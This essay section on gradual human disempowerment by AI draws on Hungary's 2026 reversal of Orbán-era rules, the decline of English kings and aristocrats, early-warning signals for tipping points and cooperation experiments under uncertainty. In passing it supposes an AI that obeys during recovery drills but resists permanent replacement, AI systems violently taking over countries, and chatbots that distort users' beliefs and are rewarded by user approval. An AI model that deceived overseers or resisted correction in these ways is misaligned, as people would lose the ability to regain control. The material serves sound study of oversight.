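*Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele 2026) describes a trap that Fidesz built into the constitution in case it lost an election. Parliament could not pass a budget without the consent of a three-member council, all appointed under Orbán. If two members refused and parliament missed the 31 March deadline, the president, also chosen for loyalty to Orbán, could dissolve it. An opposition could therefore have won an election with an ordinary majority and still been unable to undo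 much of what Fidesz had done.

On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). That was eight more than the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. Sadurski (2026) notes in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that Tisza received 54% of the vote, about the same as Fidesz in 2022, and that the electoral system turned this into about 70% of the seats.

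If seats had been proportional to votes, Tisza would have won about 107. Fidesz, with 38% of the vote, would have won about 76, enough to block any change to the constitution or a cardinal law. The electoral system that had given Fidesz its two-thirds majorities thus also allowed its opponents to reverse the changes Fidesz had made with them.

In June the new parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which bars Orbán from returning to the post. On 13 July it passed a much larger amendment by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). The amendment ended President Tamás Sulyok's term early. Scheppele had expected Sulyok to refer such a change to the Constitutional Court, where Fidesz had chosen every judge. Instead he signed it within days, according to ABC News'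 *Hungary's president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026).

OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) lists the other changes. New rules on judges' terms and ages removed four of the Constitutional Court's 15 judges, including its president. Parliament abolished the budget council's veto. It also ended the two-thirds requirement for laws on public finances, state property and sales of farmland, so later governments can change them with an ordinary majority.

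Parliament could not undo everything by vote. The remaining 11 judges stayed. The government inherited public debt of around 75% of GDP and a large deficit. It kept importing Russian energy and did not suspend the expansion of the Paks nuclear plant, for which Orbán's government had signed an agreement with the Russian company Rosatom. To recover public property that had passed to Orbán's allies, it had to set up a new office to audit assets and review past decisions. In August the new constitution was still only a plan. Similarly, in a country taking control back from AI, parliament could restore officials' authority in a day, but restoring their skills would take longer.

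Some observers also worry about the speed of the reforms. According to OSW, critics fear that removing a president in mid-term sets a precedent for any future party with two thirds of the seats. HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026) reports that Tisza wants a more proportional electoral system so that no single party can easily win a two-thirds majority. This would make it harder for a leader like Orbán to take over the state and for a successor like Magyar to reverse the takeover.

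In Poland, a pro-democracy coalition narrowly won the 2023 election after eight years of increasingly autocratic rule, but a president and a constitutional court aligned with the previous government can still block its laws. Scheppele finds that the coalition has made only modest gains in nearly three years.

Hungary could become the first clear exception to the ten-year pattern, but it is too early to tell. One election and a few months of reform do not show that democracy has returned to its earlier level or that it will stay there.

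### Kings and landowners

Some groups never got their power back. In the 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud cites the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections, mostly knew the entrepreneurs and could see what was happening. Yet most of the new wealth went to other people, and Duvenaud believes the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. He also cites the monarchy, which once had absolute power and now has very little room to act. Kulveit makes the same point about the monarchy, noting that British officials still collect taxes in the king's name.

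In the forum discussion between Davidson and Kulveit, one reader objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was beheaded. His son regained the throne but had to accept more restrictions. James II defied Parliament again and lost the throne to a successor who gave up most royal powers. After French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI, British kings gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked. The reader argued that the AI equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over a few countries while the others surrendered, which is closer to the familiar story of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

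The restoration of Charles II in 1660 shows that a group can recover a good deal of power before losing it permanently, which makes it hard to say when the kings in Duvenaud's example passed their point of no return. A reader also pointed out that medieval kings depended on nobles who could remove them, so they may never have had as much power to lose as Duvenaud suggests.

The objection has less force against the example of the aristocrats. They lost economic influence because other people grew rich from factories and trade, not because an army took their land, and most of their political influence followed later. In 1911 the House of Lords gave up its power to veto most laws after the government threatened to create hundreds of new lords to outvote it. The threat was not violent, and by then the aristocrats were too weak to resist it. They lost economic influence first and the formal veto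 later, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues expect for people in general.

Persuasion may also have played a part. A commenter in the discussion also noted that most of the best writers were commoners, and that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire although he attacked its privileges. If AI systems wrote the most engaging books and films, people might similarly come to accept arguments for giving AI more power. But the commenter doubted the comparison, because France had very few writers as witty as Voltaire, while AI could make engaging work cheap to produce. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of it, their share might be as entertaining as the rest.

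Duvenaud and Kulveit chose kings and aristocrats as examples because they lost power, so these cases show that a dominant group can lose its power for good, but not how often that happens. The losses were also mild in that many aristocratic families stayed rich and the royal family kept its palaces. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, this was mostly relative disempowerment.

### When rulers no longer need people

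The main reason to doubt that any of these cases apply to AI is that the people who took power still needed other people. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because the states needed them. Countries that educated people and gave them political power built stronger armies and more productive economies. The autocrats in V-Dem's data also needed workers, officials and soldiers.

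In V-Dem's account, democracies recover largely because judges rule against the government, election officials count the votes honestly, and large crowds protest. In Hungary, the officials who had served Orbán kept working for Magyar. If AI systems did the work of these judges and officials and followed the government's instructions, an opposition could win just as much public support but have no one able to act on it.

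The winners were also human, and human autocrats grow old, quarrel with their allies and make mistakes, such as calling a referendum that they then lose. AI systems might make mistakes too, but they need not age, and a government could copy a reliable system thousands of times. Some countries also recovered with outside help. Many of the turnarounds in the 1940s happened in European countries that foreign armies liberated from occupation by Nazi Germany or its allies. If every country lost control to AI, no free country would be left to help.

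The historical rates of recovery are therefore too high as estimates for a society in which AI does most of the work. No one knows how much too high, because no government has ever been able to do without its people.

The historical rates of reversal could be too low for the early stages of a decline, while people still do most of the work and the AI systems obey them. Orbán and his appointees wanted to keep their positions, whereas an AI system that reliably follows instructions would not resist being replaced. A benefits office that regretted using such a system might only have to cancel a contract and rehire its staff, which would be much easier than removing an autocrat. Once AI can do nearly everything, though, citizens may be more like the English landowners, whose rivals had found a source of wealth that did not depend on them.

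## Whether a threshold could be detected before it is crossed

Taking control back from AI would probably be much easier early in a decline than later, so people would want to know how close they were to a threshold. They could measure how much influence they still have, watch for statistical signs that society is recovering more slowly from shocks, or test recovery directly by taking work back from AI for a while.

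### Measuring the level

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and government. In the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Their cultural indicators include how much of the most widely consumed content AI produces and how many people have close relationships with AI systems. In government, they would track AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of new laws, as a rough measure of whether people can still understand them.

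Some of these indicators are hard to define. If an AI system ranks 200 job applicants and a manager interviews the top three, it is unclear who made the decision. A company could also make itself look human-run by having a person sign everything. Kulveit and colleagues point out that there is often no external reference point for judging how well a whole economy or state serves people. Combining the indicators into one number would require someone to decide how to weigh a lost job against a lost vote. Sienicki and Sienicki note that any such assessment includes value judgements about which forms of influence matter.

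The first large-scale measurement of disempowerment concerns individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

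| What the ratings recorded | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that the user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (1 in 5,600) |

The second and third rates are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The potential for harm was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed. Users also approved of these cases more often than average, so training an AI on user approval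 could unintentionally make the problem worse.

None of these rates measures *h*. Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, or if their judgements or actions don't fit their own values. This definition doesn't depend on how much power a person has, so even a president can count as disempowered for believing a flattering chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues expect people working with AI to outcompete people working alone before AI replaces either group. If those working with AI mostly passed on its judgements, people could lose much of their influence without economic indicators showing it. Labour's share of GDP, for example, could stay at 60%.

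### A threshold that moves

Even with a perfect measure of *h*, people could not judge the danger well unless they also knew where the threshold was. In the small model of feedback loops, the tipping point is *d*/*r*, the pressure to delegate divided by the strength of human correction. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that *h* falls from 0.70 to 0.65 over five years while cheaper AI moves the tipping point from 0.40 to 0.60. An index of human control would fall by five points, but the margin above the tipping point would shrink from 30 points to five.

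Governments would therefore also need to measure the pressure and the correction. They could compare the cost of AI with that of human labour in each occupation, and record how long it takes to correct a harmful automated decision after somebody discovers it. Nobody knows how to convert such figures into *d* and *r*, but governments could at least use them to see whether correction was keeping up.

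### Slower recovery as a warning

Critical slowing down could warn of a tipping point even if no one knows where it is. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) compare a stable system to a ball that sits in a steep-sided well and rolls back quickly after a push. Near a tipping point the well is shallower, so the ball returns more slowly. They cite Scheffer and colleagues (2009) for the idea that such signs could be used across many kinds of system.

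The small model, d*h*/d*t* = *h*(1 − *h*)(*r* · *h* − *d*), shows how this works. Let *x* = 1 − *h* be the share of control that people don't hold. When *x* is small, *h* is close to 1 and the equation becomes approximately

d*x*/d*t* = −(*r* − *d*)*x*.

After a small shock, people therefore win back what they lost at a rate of *r* − *d* a year, and the loss shrinks to about 37% of its original size in 1/(*r* − *d*) years. With *r* = 0.25:

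| Pressure, *d* | Recovery rate, *r* − *d* | Recovery time | Tipping point, *d*/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 7 years | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 10 years | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 20 years | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0 | No recovery | 1.00 |

Suppose a financial crisis leads governments to hand 4% of all control to AI in a hurry. At *d* = 0.10, people win back most of it within seven years, but at *d* = 0.20 this takes 20 years. The pressure increases by the same amount from row to row, but the recovery time rises slowly at first and then very fast. The recovery rate falls evenly, so it gives a clearer warning than the recovery time.

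Researchers often have no single shock to study, so they look at ordinary fluctuations. As recovery slows, each measurement becomes more like the one before it (higher autocorrelation), and the fluctuations usually grow (higher variance). Dakos and colleagues reviewed 20 years of research and found that most early warnings performed well in most case studies. But the same signs can precede smooth changes, so they don't prove that a tipping point is near.

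The method also needs a normal state that the system returns to. In the small model, that state is full human control. A society at *h* = 0.7 that loses a point every year has no such state, so it is unclear what slower recovery would mean there. The method might work better for a single institution with a stable routine, such as an appeals office that overturns about the same share of automated decisions every month.

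### Short records and false alarms

Even in a society that fits the model, the signal would be hard to detect. If *d* rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the correlation between one year's measurement and the next rises from about 0.86 to 0.95. With 30 years of data at *d* = 0.10, the standard error of this correlation is about 0.09, as large as the rise itself. Separating the two cases by two standard errors would take about 170 years of data for each. Measuring monthly would hardly help, because each measurement would mostly repeat the information in the one before.

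Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, tested how often such signals mislead. They used records of a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and the climate before an ice age. For each record they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, then simulated 500 new records from each. They tried to tell the two kinds of record apart by looking for a trend in variance and, separately, by fitting both models to the data. The table shows the share of approaching collapses each method detected when 5% of stable systems triggered a false alarm.

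| Record | Measurements | Trend in variance | Fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Ice age | 121 | 5% | 100% |

Variance predicted collapse no better than chance in the water flea and ice-age data. Using it to catch 90% of approaching collapses in the ice-age data would have meant false alarms for 93% of stable systems. The conditions were favourable, because the simulated systems behaved as the methods assume. Model fitting worked perfectly on the longest record, but AI has been in wide use for only a few years and nobody has a tested model of how society responds to it.

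Studying only past collapses can also make a warning sign seem more reliable than it is. In a companion paper, *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations under constant conditions and examined 266 that died out by chance. Many showed rising variance or autocorrelation beforehand, because a run of bad luck looks like a trend. A researcher who studied only these populations would have thought the signs worked. Prosecutors make the same mistake when they argue that a suspect must be guilty because few innocent people would match the description.

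Historians who looked for warning signs of lost political power only in aristocracies and democracies that fell would probably find some, but they would also need to know how often the same signs appeared in those that survived. Repeated experiments avoid this problem. Nobody can rerun a civilisation, but comparing hundreds of similar town councils that adopt AI at different times might be close enough to be useful.

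### Change that gives little warning

Slower recovery is mainly a sign of a gradual approach to a critical level. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes two other ways for a system to tip. A random disturbance can push the system out of its stable state, or conditions can change so fast that the system fails to keep up with its stable state, even though that state still exists.

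In their simplest model of the second case, a system recovers at a rate *m* while its stable state moves at a steady speed *v*, and the gap between them settles at *v*/*m*. Suppose regulators close 20% of the gap each year between the expertise they have and the expertise they need, and can no longer supervise AI once the gap exceeds 15 points. If their needs grow by two points a year, the gap settles at 10 and they can still supervise AI. If their needs grow by four points a year, the gap grows from zero toward 20 and passes 15 after about seven years. Their recovery rate stays at 20% throughout, so critical slowing down would give no warning. Regulators could have supervised the same AI systems if they had arrived more slowly. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) also describes points of no return that arise when level and speed interact.

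Sudden shocks are even harder to anticipate. A society at *h* = 0.9 with a tipping point of 0.8 could look healthy until a war led its government to hand 12% of all control to AI within a month. Its earlier fluctuations would contain no information about the war.

Warning times can be even shorter when several systems affect each other. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) models a slow system that influences a faster one. When the slow system tips, it can make the fast one tip too, and warnings for the fast one may appear only while the slow one is already tipping. For example, a labour market might weaken for 20 years and then collapse over two years, with democratic politics failing during the collapse. People watching politics would get at most about two years' notice.

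According to the same paper, a useful warning requires conditions that change slowly compared with the system, little random noise, a reliable estimate of stability, and a trend that can be projected forward. AI development probably fails to meet the first and last requirements, so the absence of warning signs would be poor evidence of safety.

### Practising recovery

Dakos and colleagues say the most direct way to detect critical slowing down is to time a system's return to normal after a disturbance. This method needs a clear disturbance and a known normal state, which are often missing in the real world. A recovery drill would supply both. A government could take a function back from AI for two weeks every year and record how long people took to restore normal service, what it cost, how many mistakes they made and which cases they couldn't handle.

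Other fields already practise working without automation. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, partly in case satellite navigation failed or came under attack. Drills also maintain the skills they test, which fits Park and colleagues' finding that occasional AI failures left simulated people more skilled.

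Suppose a benefits office needs three days to restore normal service in its first annual drill, then four, six and twelve days in the next three. Its recovery rate falls by 1/12 each year, from 1/3 a day to 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12. If that trend continued, the office could not recover at all in the fifth year, even though twelve days may sound tolerable.

The predicted date of failure depends on how the trend is expected to continue, though. After only the first two drills, a straight line through the rates would put failure three years away. But for the type of tipping point researchers study most often, the square of the rate falls in a straight line, which would put failure little more than a year away. An office should therefore respond to a worsening trend well before the predicted date of failure.

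A more serious limitation of drills is that nobody resists them. The company that supplies the AI cooperates because it will have the contract back in two weeks. In a real attempt to regain control, the company might sue, lobby ministers or withhold data. A capable AI system that sought power might also obey during drills but resist a permanent change.

A successful drill is evidence that people still have the skills and the means to use them. It is weak evidence that they could coordinate against opposition or win. Real disputes are better evidence of that. A regulator could record how long companies take to obey orders to suspend an AI system, how often they appeal, and how often the orders are upheld. If compliance times rose from a week to a year, that would be worrying even if every drill went well. A low number of disputes would not necessarily be reassuring, since people may hide their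 opposition or think it is useless to complain.

### Agreeing before anyone has located the danger

If nobody can locate the threshold in advance, people would have to agree to avoid it without knowing exactly where it is. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment on whether people can do this. In it, 500 students in Germany played a game in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15.

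The average threshold was always 150 chips, but some groups knew it exactly and others knew only a range. Players first proposed a total and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. After everyone had contributed, a computer drew the threshold at random from the range.

If players act out of self-interest, their behaviour should change sharply at a certain level of uncertainty. Once a group's total is inside a range of width *w*, buying another of the expensive chips costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 return and lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*w*. That reduction is worth €15/*w* to the player, so the chip is worth buying only if *w* is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8.

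| Threshold | Results of the ten groups | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed as the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 to 20, as predicted. An earlier paper by Barrett and Dannenberg, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not have this effect. This suggests that narrowing down where the danger from AI begins would help cooperation more than describing disempowerment more vividly. The range is currently very wide, because researchers disagree about whether a threshold exists at all. Warning people of an uncertain threshold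 may still be worthwhile, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

A later warning could narrow the range, but it might come too late. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a ten-round game in groups of five. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 145 and 155. They contributed much more after the warning, but only 36% of these groups reached 150 tokens, compared with 28% of the groups told from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200. The difference was not statistically significant.

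The rules explain part of this. A group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so one that had contributed 60 before then needed 90 of the remaining 100 to reach 150. But even among groups that knew from the beginning that they needed exactly 150, only 64% succeeded, so knowing the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation when the necessary sacrifice is large.

These games were simpler than decisions about AI. The players knew that a threshold existed and all faced the same kind of loss, whereas the owners of AI companies may profit from a handover that harms others. But governments, unlike the players, can inspect and punish each other. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to enforce cooperation on protecting the ozone layer.

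### A forecast of 2027

Some people have tried to put a date on the threshold anyway. One simulation posted on an online forum estimates that the chance to intervene ends around 2027. It models how AI companies gain power and how society responds. In the model, the public becomes aware of the problem about 1.5 years after unemployment visibly rises, and laws follow about 2.5 years after that. Meanwhile, lobbying weakens new and existing laws. The author defines a crisis as AI companies holding 60% of power, and describes that figure as a modelling choice.

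The date of that crisis depends mainly on how fast AI replaces workers. It is about 2031 in the fastest scenario, 2038 if replacement follows Dario Amodei's public estimates, and 2041 under a slower consensus forecast. Subtracting the four years of delay gives 2027, 2034 and 2037, respectively. The simulation is more elaborate than this, but its headline date clearly depends heavily on the fastest scenario.

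The simulation's results also depend on its assumptions about lobbying. It multiplies the strength of laws by the fraction that lobbying leaves intact. If laws have half their possible strength, the net response is 7.5% when lobbying removes 85% of their effect and 25% when it removes half. The author based the growth of lobbying on figures such as a sevenfold increase in OpenAI's spending in one year, a rate that is unlikely to continue for long, and considers this the part of the model with the least evidence.

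The author also expects the dates could be wrong by three to five years, so 2027 is a weak basis for planning. The simulation treats the AI companies as a fairly united group and leaves out limits on energy. It also models a few companies gaining power over everyone else, so even an accurate date would not mark the point when humanity as a whole could no longer regain control from AI. The simulation is most useful as a reminder that delays in awareness and legislation add up.

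### Acting without knowing where the threshold is

One response is to keep a safety margin. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of polar ice sheets, which tipped in the past when the atmosphere contained between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Scientists proposed the bottom of that range as the safe limit. If the tipping point for human control might lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, the equivalent would be to keep control above 0.6.

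The margin also has to cover delays. If *h* were falling by 0.02 a year, and people took three years to notice and four to pass and enforce a law, *h* would fall by 0.14 before the law worked. To stop the fall at 0.6, those seven years would have to begin when *h* was still 0.74.

Nobody can measure *h*, so real margins would need units that an inspector can check, such as days or numbers of staff. For example, if a hospital could safely manage for ten days while its staff took over from AI, the rule might require them to do it in four. At a ministry, an inspector could check whether 200 people can do its work without AI. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that climate tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to trigger action or serve as goals for governments. The same probably applies to a threshold such as *h* = 0.6.

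Governments can also restrict steps they couldn't undo, even if they don't know where the threshold is. They would need to ask how each step could be reversed, who would have to agree and whether anyone has tried reversing it. Letting AI draft letters would need little scrutiny. Dismissing the last trained staff, allowing AI systems to own property or removing the manual controls from a power grid would need much more. A ministry might have to pass a drill in taking back control before each further handover, and give every permission an expiry date.

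Steps that are reversible one at a time may not be reversible together. Ten ministries could each pass a drill for taking work back from AI by relying on the same 200 reserve officials, then all need those officials in the same week. Limits on handing work to AI would therefore have to cover the total amount as well as the speed.

A hospital that keeps spare staff has less money for treatment, and a slower handover to AI delays whatever good it would have done. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value is lost to limits on AI's influence, the stronger the incentive to get around them, and that countries that ignore them may end up with the most powerful economies. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, though perhaps important ones.

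Penalties could make the limits easier to sustain, and Barrett and Dannenberg's game gives a rough idea of how large the penalties must be. When the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, an expensive chip bought inside that range was worth €0.20 to the person who paid €1 for it, so a fine of €0.80 for each missing chip would have made up the difference. With a range of 140 to 160, a fine of €0.20 would have been enough. Governments that can't locate the threshold precisely could still cooperate, but would need stronger penalties than if they knew where it was.
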